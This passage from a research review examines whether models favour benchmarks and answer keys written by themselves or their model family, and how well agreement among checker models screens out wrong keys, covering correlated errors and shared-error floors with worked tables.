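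A judge model's bias toward its own family may come largely from familiar wording. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured how well judge models could predict the text they were judging. They gave each successive piece of text a typical probability of about 50% in answers from their own family, compared with 25% in answers from other families. Controlling for this familiarity reduced the estimated preference for the judge's own family by 61%. This is a correlation and applies only to tests that a model grades.

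### Repetitive texts and easier texts

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for why a model has an advantage on its own texts, one about topic and one about style. In some runs, the generator also had to write a reference translation of each text. These texts were easier to translate, especially Gemini's. The MetricX-QE error score for Gemini's Bemba texts fell from 8.5 to 2.7, while GPT's fell from 5.3 to 4.8 and Claude's hardly changed. Xu and colleagues infer that a model avoids writing what it can't translate.

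This can't be the only reason, because each model still favoured itself when it wrote the texts alone. Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to style. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled the other models' texts. The same phrases recurred many times in 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT's, but in none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones repeats a single word dozens of times. Gemini still translated it as a normal paragraph, ending with a remark about "carrying out various other activities".

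Xu and colleagues suggest that a model handles its own repetitive text better than other models do, but the evidence is weak. Their percentages imply that Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of the 89 repetitive texts it had written, while GPT removed it from 8 of those texts and Claude from 5. GPT wrote only 23 repetitive texts and showed no consistent advantage on them.

The diversity-filter experiment is stronger because it changes the texts and measures the result. Xu and colleagues took three sets of 50 from each model's 200 texts: those most similar to the model's other texts, those least similar, and a random sample. They graded the translations with MetricX-QE.

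| Texts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| most repetitive | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| random | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| most varied | −0.17 | −0.20 | +0.05 |

All three models showed significantly less bias on the varied texts than on the repetitive ones. But Gemini and GPT kept most of their advantage, so repetition explains only part of the bias. When the models graded the translations themselves, the filter helped Gemini and Claude but made no significant difference for GPT.

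Favouritism was also much weaker when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' better command of English, in which all three write varied text. But the graders' bias was also weaker in that direction when people had written the texts, which a model's writing habits can't explain. Changing the direction of translation changes the grader's task as well as the texts.

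A second experiment, in which the models wrote questions for chatbots, gave a similar but less clear result. Gemini's self-bias was close to zero in English and −0.39 in Bemba. GPT's was about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba.

### Changing only the generator

Newer models show the same kind of favouritism. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models judge conversations. Each item has two conversations about the same document, one with a planted flaw. The tested model must identify the worse conversation, the turn containing the flaw and the type of flaw. The key comes from the generator's instructions on which flaw to plant, so it doesn't depend on the generator answering a question.

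GPT-5.5 generated the main set. Tang and colleagues then used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate a second, smaller set with the same documents, prompts and checks. On the second set, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models stayed in almost the same order, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first on both sets.

The second set had only 107 usable items, so the exact rankings are uncertain. The cause is also unclear. A key could still be wrong if the generator planted the flaw badly, but a separate model checked for that. The generator may recognise its own way of writing a flaw, or it may distinguish "evasion" from "disorganized" the same way it did when writing the items. Tang and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately.

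### Following a benchmark through its filters

Filtering can also create or remove favouritism after the generator has finished writing. Chou, Liu and colleagues at Tencent looked for this in *AutoCodeBench*, which they built with DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a program and some test inputs, and running the program produced the expected outputs. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a problem to fit the program. Running the program prevents arithmetic errors in the key, but the problem may still ask for something the program doesn't do. Six annotators checked problems in six programming languages and judged 87.6% valid.

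The builders then applied two filters. A small model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, tried each problem ten times, and they discarded the problems it solved every time. DeepSeek-R1 then checked for tests that didn't match their problem. Chou and colleagues tracked five models' scores on a sample that began with 3,600 problems. The table shows the percentage solved at each stage.

| Model | Before filtering | Without easy problems | Without faulty problems |
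|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9 | 28.7 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1 | 25.7 | 31.6 |
| o3 | 46.4 | 28.1 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9 | 17.1 | 22.0 |

Chou and colleagues note that removing easy problems lowered the small Qwen model's score the most, which is expected from simple arithmetic. If the filter had removed 29% of the problems and every model had solved all of those, Qwen would have lost about 25 points and Gemini about 20. The actual losses were 22.8 and 19.8.

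DeepSeek-V3 lost more than o3 at this stage and dropped below it. The builders had chosen a DeepSeek model as the filter in the hope of this kind of offsetting effect, since problems that are easy for one DeepSeek model may also be easy for another.

They also note that R1 gained the most points from its own check for faulty problems, but this too is close to what one would expect without favouritism. If the check had removed a fifth of the problems and no model had solved any of them, every score would have risen by a quarter of its original value, so higher scores would have gained more points. All five final scores are within a point of that prediction.

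Chou and colleagues conclude that their procedure may favour DeepSeek models but that the effect is minimal. The figures support this for the two filters, but they can't show whether the problems favoured DeepSeek-V3 from the start, because no other model family wrote a comparable set.

### Why the studies disagree

One difference between the studies is whether they measure the generator's own advantage or its family's.

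| Study | Whose advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | generator | 0.103 and 0.058 |
| Xu and colleagues | generator | each model first on its own benchmark |
| Tang and colleagues | generator | five and eight places higher |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | generator | 0.013 on average |
| Zheng and colleagues | family | mostly small after correction |
| Kamiński and colleagues | family | +0.5 points on average, with large gaps for some models |
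| *DevBench* (2026) | family | no evidence of an advantage |
| *SemVerBench* (2026) | family | no significant advantage |

The studies that found clear favouritism all measured the generator itself. A model may repeat its own mistakes and habits more closely than related models do. The *RankJudge* experiment supports this explanation, because its panel included other GPT and Claude models and their ranks barely changed when the generator did. It is still a conjecture that this explains the studies' different results, since the studies also differ in many other ways.

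*DevBench* provides the best evidence against a family advantage. It had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each write 684 programming tasks. A regression that accounted for each test-taker's ability and for which family wrote the task showed no systematic advantage for models from the same family as the model that wrote the task. The rankings from the three sets of tasks were also similar, with rank correlations of at least 0.91.

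Who supplies the key probably matters too. In *SILENCER*, replacing the generator's keys and wording removed most of its advantage, which is direct evidence for the combined effect of the two. It is less certain that this explains why other studies found less favouritism. *BenchBench*, for example, removed many doubtful keys but also used different tasks and models. The translation experiments show that favouritism can occur even when the keys are correct.

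Filtering is a weaker explanation. In ATAD, Yoa and colleagues kept items that the generator failed, which may have hidden an advantage, but the evidence for this is slight. In *AutoCodeBench*, the filters had little effect on the comparison between families.

Two further reasons are statistical. Some studies don't adjust for the difficulty of each family's test, and in BenchBench this adjustment reversed the sign of the result for three families. Other studies have too few items to detect a moderate advantage.

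*SemVerBench*, a test of the rules for choosing compatible software versions, has both problems. It compares a model's scores on 60 items from its own family and 120 from other families. For a model that scores around 80%, the difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so the study would detect a true ten-point advantage only about one time in three. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on its own family's items, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini scored significantly lower on its own family's items, by 14 points, but those items may have been harder.

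Contaminated human tests can distort the self-bias measured for individual models in *SILENCER*, but not the averages of 0.103 and 0.058. Most of the other studies don't use a human test as their baseline, so contamination can't have hidden favouritism in them in this way.

The language and subject of a test may also matter. Xu and colleagues tested translation and chatbot questions and found the strongest favouritism in languages the models wrote poorly. Most other studies used English or programming languages, and nobody has tested whether weak knowledge of a subject has the same effect as weak command of a language.

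None of these studies ran the most direct experiment for checking the wrong-key explanation. In that experiment, experts would correct every wrong key in several model-written tests, leaving the questions and wording unchanged. Researchers would then compare the advantage of each generator and its family before and after the corrections.

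## Screening answer keys by model agreement

Expert review of every answer key would reveal the wrong ones, but it is expensive, so many test builders check the keys with other models instead. Each model answers an item without seeing the key. If its answer differs from the key, the builder drops the item or has someone review it.

Screening rules vary. In the science benchmark by Schroeder and colleagues, the checkers saw the proposed answer and rated it. This is a weaker test, because a model may accept a plausible answer without working out its own. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) kept a generated reasoning question if either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o matched its key, on the stated assumption that such keys are correct. Under that rule, a wrong key survives if either model makes the same mistake as the generator. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), developers also screen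 training data this way, keeping an example only if enough judge models agree about it.

### What a screen removes

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items and 100 of them have wrong keys. A checking model answers all 1,000 items, and its answers match 85% of the correct keys and 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Written | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct keys | 900 | 135 | 765 |
| Wrong keys | 100 | 40 | 60 |
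| Total | 1,000 | 175 | 825 |
| Share with wrong keys | 10% | 23% | 7.3% |

The screen removes 40% of the wrong keys, but the error rate falls only from 10% to 7.3% because the test also shrinks. The new error rate depends on how often the checker matches wrong keys relative to correct ones. If it matched both equally often, the error rate would stay at 10%, however many items it removed. To bring the rate down to 1%, the checker in this example could match only about 8% of the wrong keys.

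The surviving wrong keys are also the ones that other models are more likely to share. Say that a test-taker related to the generator matched 60 of the original 100 wrong keys and an unrelated one matched 30. If 50 of the first group and 27 of the second survive, the screen has this effect:

| | Matching rate before | Matching rate after | Points from wrong keys before | Points from wrong keys after |
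|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related model | 60% | 83% | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Unrelated model | 30% | 45% | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The screen reduces the lead that the related model gets from wrong keys only from 3.0 to 2.8 points. Most of the 40 wrong keys it caught matched neither test-taker's answer, so removing them does little to make the comparison fairer.

The screen also makes the test easier. It drops 135 correctly keyed items because the checker got them wrong, and many of those items are hard for other models too. If a test-taker missed 180 of the 900 correctly keyed items, and the screen drops 81 of those 180, its accuracy on correctly keyed items rises from 80% to 87%. A model that could have solved the dropped items gets no credit for them.

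Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured pass rates close to those in the example. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from financial exams and company reports, then changed each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options or adding irrelevant text. Keeping only the answers that stayed mostly the same across these versions retained 93% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, which lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

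A stricter threshold hardly helped, because 78% of the surviving wrong answers were identical in every version of the question. Errors also didn't vary more when the models had to calculate an answer instead of choosing one. In the calculation questions, 83% of the errors passed the filter, compared with 48% in the easier of two sets of multiple-choice questions for financial analysts. Some of these "errors" may be right answers to questions with wrong keys, since right answers would be just as stable across versions.

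This filter compares a model with itself, as BenchMaker's does. Zhang and colleagues also compared the two models on 4,264 matched observations. Both were wrong on 282, while about 45 would be expected if their errors were independent. A checker from another company would therefore have missed some of the same questions.

### Dropping or reviewing disputed items

In the example, 135 of the 175 disputed items had correct keys. A builder who drops all 175 loses more than three correctly keyed items for each wrong key removed. Reviewing the items instead would keep those with correct keys, but it takes time.

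In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a label is faulty when models dispute it. They flagged an image label when two models both disagreed with it, and compared their flags with those of an older method. Human annotators judged the label faulty in about two thirds of the cases that only the new method had flagged. That share fell as Hao and colleagues accepted flags from less confident models. They applied the same approach to MMLU, but there GPT-4o decided whether a flagged answer key was wrong. Any mistake GPT-4o shared with the two models would have counted as a confirmed fault.

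A label is not necessarily wrong when every model disagrees with it. Land and Bikel inspected 27 items on which every generative model on their panel disagreed with the recorded preference between two responses. Some labels were wrong, but in several cases the choice was a matter of taste. For one geometry problem, both responses found the right point by the same method and differed only in how they presented the mathematics.

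A majority vote can also override a model that has the right answer. In the Colombian law study, Manrique and colleagues found that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, about 14 percentage points more than their majority vote. So when the majority was wrong, at least one other model was usually right, though with 15 models and four options, some of those models will have been right by chance. A builder who reviews every item with a dissenting vote will catch more wrong keys than one who trusts the majority, but will have many more items to read.

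### Why independent models might settle on the right answer

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) makes the best case for screening by agreement. A problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that solve it correctly must agree, while models that fail can give different answers. If several separately trained models give the same answer, it is therefore probably right. Asking one model several times works less well, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

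Liu had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve problems from seven benchmarks without seeing one another's work. In one experiment, Qwen wrote 12 solutions to each of 30 competition problems. Qwen's most common answer was right on 11 problems, while the answer with the most support from the panel was right on 17. The other 13 problems had no correct solution among the 12, so no method of choosing among them could have done better.

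Error correlations averaged 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different families. The cross-family correlation was lower than the Qwen one on only two of the five benchmarks, so mixing families had no consistent advantage over mixing Qwen sizes.

### Calculating the shared-error floor

Agreement can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. Liu calls the share of questions on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer the *shared-error floor*, and estimates it from three inputs:

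- *a*, the models' average accuracy
- *ρ*, the average error correlation between pairs of models
- *s*, the chance that a model that is wrong gives the particular wrong answer that other mistaken models tend to give

The calculation assumes that questions vary in difficulty and that all the models are equally likely to get a given question right. For a panel of *M* models, with k = 1/ρ − 1, the floor is

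sᴹ × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)]

The product in square brackets is the chance that all the models are wrong, and sᴹ is the chance that they all give the common wrong answer.

For three models with an accuracy of 0.8, an error correlation of 0.3 and an *s* of 0.5, *k* is 2.33 and the bracketed terms are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.57. These are the probabilities that the first model is wrong, that the second is wrong when the first is, and that the third is wrong when the first two are. Multiplied together, they show that all three models are wrong on 5.0% of questions. All three give the common wrong answer on an eighth (0.5³) of those, so the floor is about 0.6%. If their errors were independent, the floor would be 0.2³ × 0.5³, or 0.1%.

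The same model can describe a screen if one of the three models is the generator and the other two are checkers that must both match its key. The floor is then the share of all items that pass with a wrong key. All three models are right on 61.4% of items, so about 1.0% of the surviving keys are wrong, down from 20% before the screen. The screen also discards 23% of the correctly keyed items.

That result depends heavily on *s*. Under Liu's assumptions, two models that are both wrong match with probability *s*², so they match 25% of the time when *s* is 0.5. Kim and colleagues found average match rates of 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on HELM. The table shows the results at those rates, with accuracy and error correlation unchanged.

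| Agreement when both are wrong | *s* | Shared-error floor | Wrong keys among surviving items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 42% | 0.65 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 60% | 0.77 | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The screen removes most of the wrong keys in every row. It works better here than in the first example because it uses two checkers and because the generator's mistakes resemble theirs no more than any other model's would. If the checkers are related to the generator, more wrong keys will remain.

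A builder can't get these inputs from agreement alone, because each depends on knowing which answers are right. Liu suggests that a few hundred questions with known answers are enough.

### Measured floors

Liu reports how often the four-model panel was unanimous and how accurate its unanimous answers were. These results give the share of unanimous answers that were wrong, which is the figure that matters most for screening.

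| Benchmark | Panel unanimous | Unanimous and wrong (the floor) | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 85.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 53.4% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
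| GPQA (graduate science) | 13.1% | 3.0% | 23.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 48.0% | 14.3% | 29.8% |

Agreement worked very well on MATH-500. The perfect results on AIME are weaker evidence, since the panel was unanimous on only 16 of the 60 problems. OlympiadBench had a higher floor than GPQA, although Liu describes the floor as near zero in mathematics and higher in science. The two benchmarks look very different in the last column because the panel was unanimous on only 26 of the 198 GPQA questions. The grader marked 6 of those 26 answers wrong.

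Liu's predicted floors were within 0.9 percentage points of the measured ones on average, but only after Liu let wrong answers cluster on several options instead of one. The simple formula, which assumed a single option, predicted a floor of 41% for MMLU-Pro, almost three times the measured value. Even the refined formula predicted a floor of only 2.2% for OlympiadBench.

The high floor on MMLU-Pro is more likely due to real shared mistakes, wrong keys or faulty grading than to the ten-option format, which Liu says forces wrong answers to coincide. More options make coincidences rarer. Four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all match once in 729 times, compared with once in 27 times with three wrong options.

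The scores are surprisingly low, so faulty grading is a real possibility. The panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of GPQA questions and 46% of MMLU-Pro questions. In Ding's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was right on 63% of 48 sampled GPQA questions. The decoding settings don't obviously explain the difference, because each panel member used a standard method, writing numbered steps and a final answer and always choosing the most likely next word.

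The low scores may come from how the experiment presented the questions or graded the answers. Liu says that the grader compared letter choices, but the GPQA answers quoted in the paper are numbers and phrases, so the models may not have seen the options, and the grader may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. Liu doesn't explain the low scores, and until someone does, the GPQA and MMLU-Pro floors are rough figures at best.

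### The six unanimous errors on GPQA

Liu examined all six GPQA questions on which every model in the panel was marked wrong. On two of them, the models' answers were right. In one of these, the models gave two acidity values in a sentence where the key listed them with a semicolon, and the grader didn't recognize the match. That leaves four errors in 198 questions, or 2.0%.

In the first of the four, the models gave a heat of formation as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. In the second, they linked an absorption line to hydrogen, while the key named the cold atomic gas between stars. In the third, they calculated that a particle makes 2,500 revolutions in an accelerator, but the key has 3,536. In the fourth, they named a fluorine compound but left out the part of the name that describes the compound's three-dimensional arrangement.

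Liu concludes that models fail together because they have learned the same conventions. That fits the choice of units, but choosing a unit is not a false belief, and a model that could see the options might well have picked the right one. Cold atomic gas is mostly hydrogen, so the second answer may also have been incomplete rather than wrong. Only the accelerator calculation clearly gave a different result. The true floor on GPQA could therefore be well below 2%, at least for this panel and this way of asking.

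Liu's evidence also comes from selecting answers to questions that people wrote, not from checking model-written keys. A checker might also match a wrong model-written key by following cues in the generator's wording, as the *Shared Imagination* experiment suggested.

### Confident agreement on wrong answers

Ding tested how well the frequency of a model's most common answer predicts whether that answer is right. Fifty-three students on a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, asking each GPQA or AIME question 50 times. Frequency and correctness were positively correlated in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

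The full-sized GPT-4.1 was the most consistent on GPQA, but its consistency was the least informative about whether its answers were correct. In 77% of cases, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Discarding the other cases would have lowered the error rate of its most common answer only from 52% to 48%. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when told to reason step by step, the same filter would have lowered the error rate from 42% to 28%.

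Liu's results are more favorable to using agreement among one model's repeated answers. On the AIME 2024 problems, repeated answers from one model led to the right answer less often than a mixed panel did, but the strength of their agreement was a better guide to whether the chosen answer was right. Ding's findings count mainly against filters in which the generator answers its own questions again. In Ding's smaller comparison, which is relevant to checking across companies, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models were marked wrong on the same 6 of 46 questions. On one of these, every model answered D where the key was B, so the key may be wrong.

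When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both tended to choose it repeatedly. On average, GPT-4.1 gave it in 84 to 93% of its answers, and the Claude models in 70 to 87%. A test builder who kept only the items that both models answered confidently would therefore have kept most of these errors.

### Agreement on questions of judgment

Agreement may be even less informative when the answer is a matter of interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 why pupils had made mistakes in online mathematics lessons. For each of 100 transcript excerpts, the model chose one of five explanations, such as a slip in carrying out a correct method or a gap in understanding, or said there was too little evidence.

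The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Between pairs of models | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Each model with the human reference | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| Majority vote of the models with the human reference | 0.57 |
| The two human raters, before discussion | 0.59 |

The models agreed with one another more than with the human reference, and a majority vote was no better than the best single model. Whatever the human label was, the models' most common mistake was to diagnose a gap in understanding. In one excerpt, the recording cut off before the pupil finished answering. The human raters judged that there was too little evidence, but all three models diagnosed a gap.

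The human reference is also uncertain. The two raters initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts and settled those cases by discussion. Before that, they agreed with each other about as well as the models agreed with the final reference, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. The models also worked from identical instructions and examples, which may have pushed them toward the same interpretation. Cohn and colleagues deliberately chose many excerpts of easily confused kinds.

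Even with those reservations, the study shows how misleading a screen could be on such material. If one of these models had written the labels and the other two had checked them, most labels would have passed, including many that the human raters would have rejected. Questions with a calculable answer are less exposed to this problem, so builders have more reason to be cautious about items that ask for the best diagnosis, the main theme or the most appropriate response.

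### A recent data set that one model wrote and checked

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, screened the labelled messages they used to train and test Laya, a small model that picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a customer's request. Qwen3.8-27B wrote short messages to fit chosen answers. The same model then saw only each message and the options, and picked an answer. Khan and Misri kept a message only if this answer matched the one it was written to fit.

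*Maya a1* (Khan and Logesh L, 2026), a companion paper on the same data, reports how many messages in each category passed this check.

| Category | Written | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Hindi and English | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| Sentiment | 111 | 106 | 95% |
| Hardware faults | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| Support tickets stored as data | 90 | 58 | 64% |
| Urgency | 477 | 229 | 48% |

More than half of the urgency messages failed the check. Urgency is a three-level scale, so many of them may have fallen between two levels. If so, the check kept the clearest cases and left few of the borderline messages that a real support desk receives. Khan and Logesh L acknowledge that the check drops hard but valid cases and can't remove errors that Qwen makes consistently.

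No human labelled any of the data. As an outside check, gemma4-31b, a model from another family, answered all 1,065 test items. Its answers matched 96.5% of the labels, all but 37.

That result shows that the labels aren't peculiar to Qwen, and it gives a reviewer 37 items to check first. Those items seem more doubtful than the rest, since Laya, after training on Qwen's labels, was wrong on 40% of them and only 12% of the others. Many may be borderline cases rather than mistakes. On questions with named options, gemma picked the alternative that Laya was most likely to confuse with the recorded answer in about half of its disagreements.

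But 96.5% is gemma's score on the test, not the share of correct labels, so it also depends on how many of Qwen's wrong labels gemma matches.

If gemma made all 37 mistakes, every label could be right. If gemma matched every correct label, then by the formula for scores the share of wrong labels is 0.035/(1 − m), where *m* is gemma's matching rate:

| Wrong labels that gemma matches | Largest possible share of wrong labels |
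|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 8.7% |
| 80% | 17.4% |

The first screen probably raised gemma's matching rate, because it left mainly Qwen's stable errors. *Maya a1* uses the same agreement figures twice, once as evidence that the labels are sound and once as gemma's accuracy on the task. Khan and Misri also treat about 97% as the highest accuracy a model could reach on the test. A model that shared more of Qwen's errors than gemma does could score higher. To narrow the range, people would have to check a random sample of the 1,028 labels on which the two models agreed.

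## Choosing which models check the keys, and how many

Software engineers faced the same choice decades ago. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's output. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting any output they agreed on, much as a benchmark builder accepts a key that a second model confirms. Both methods assume that separately written programs rarely fail on the same input.

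In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. A thoroughly tested 28th version supplied the correct outputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent.

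The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

Voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for a vote of three. The rate for a vote of three would have been about 0.000001 if failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent, yet a vote of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A second opinion is therefore worth having, but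 it helps much less than it would if errors were independent.

### How often two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett and colleagues studied the simplest version of this problem for language models, in which two models judge the same fixed claims. They used 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five data sets: short factual statements, popular misconceptions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, pairs of texts where one may follow from the other, and film reviews. *False agreement* is the share of false claims that both models accept.

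Let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' error rates. Score each model 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and multiply the two scores. The product is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the rate of false agreement. The covariance of the two scores is that average minus p₁p₂. It also equals the error correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a score of this kind has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

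false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that two independent models would have, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%. The standard deviations are 0.300 and 0.218, which gives these results:

| Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% |
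| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5%, because the two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. With these error rates, the correlation between their errors can't exceed 0.69.

If the first model generates the keys and the second checks them, the share of wrong keys that pass the check is false agreement divided by p₁. This share is 22% at a correlation of 0.26 and 29% at 0.36. These figures apply to true-or-false questions. When a question has several wrong options, a wrong key passes only if the checker picks the same wrong option, so fewer wrong keys get through.

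### A more distant checker or a more accurate one

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. They used probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the model treats a claim as true.

| Type of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
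|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both types of probe, but it lowered false agreement by less than a percentage point with one type and not at all with the other. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so family explained very little of the difference between pairs.

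Part of the reason is that two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the comparison became 9.8% against 8.9% with mass-mean probes and 8.4% for both groups with logistic ones. When they also matched the models by size, the fall in correlation was no longer statistically significant, though only 72 comparisons remained.

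These results may understate how much a distant checker helps a benchmark builder, because correlation accounts for a larger share of false agreement when the generator and checker are more accurate. The probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of false claims, and the independent term makes up about half of false agreement at that error rate. It makes up less than a fifth in the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, where the same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, removes nearly a quarter of false agreement.

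With the formula, we can compare the two qualities directly. Each checker below reviews the keys of a generator that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Checker | Error rate | Correlation with generator | Wrong keys that pass | Correct keys disputed, as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 5% | 0.36 | 29% | 2.1% |
| Unrelated | 5% | 0.26 | 22% | 2.8% |
| Related, more accurate | 3% | 0.36 | 21% | 0.9% |
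| Unrelated, less accurate | 8% | 0.26 | 29% | 5.1% |

Switching to an unrelated checker helps about as much as cutting the related checker's error rate from 5% to 3%. An unrelated checker with an 8% error rate passes as many wrong keys as the related one with a 5% error rate, and it disputes more than twice as many correct keys.

A checker's accuracy and its independence from the generator may not vary separately in practice, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors. But the checker with a 3% error rate would lose its whole advantage only if its correlation with the generator rose from 0.36 to 0.50.

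Gorbett and colleagues' results show that choosing models only for low correlation can increase false agreement. On the short factual statements, the least correlated pair had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On the questions about a passage, the rates were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs consisted of weaker models, whose extra mistakes outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

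Their comparison of probes with written verdicts shows how accuracy affects false agreement. After an adjustment made both methods accept the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for two models' yes-or-no outputs and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. With probes, the independent term was 3.9 points lower and the correlation term only 0.3 points lower. Builders usually can't apply probes to commercial models, whose internal activity is not public, but the result shows that making fewer mistakes can reduce false agreement considerably without any gain in independence.

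Before that adjustment, false agreement between the written verdicts was 30.2%, because the models answered yes too readily. A checker that only has to approve a proposed key may do the same. The models in this experiment gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first, so a checker that works out its own answer could do considerably better.

A different kind of program may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with three ordinary language models at marking essays, chat replies and chemistry answers against set criteria. When the decision model Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, whereas 50.3% would be expected if their errors were independent. For the other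 decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Some of that overlap may come from the human labels. On most of the scales, Jev and the language models all gave lower marks than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Even so, a builder can't assume that a checker with an unusual design will catch what the others miss.

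### Catching contradictions with opposite claims

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without that knowledge. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and asked about the two separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, a lower bound on false agreement.

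Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Those verdicts are wrong but don't contradict each other, so they look the same as correct verdicts to anyone without the right answers.

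The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on how often the models contradict themselves. At the models' usual threshold for saying yes, the share was 71 to 98%, depending on the data set. Much of that came from the models' tendency to accept any claim. Adjusting for this tendency lowered the share to between 30 and 78%. For mass-mean probes trained on both claims in each pair, it was as low as 5% on the questions about a passage.

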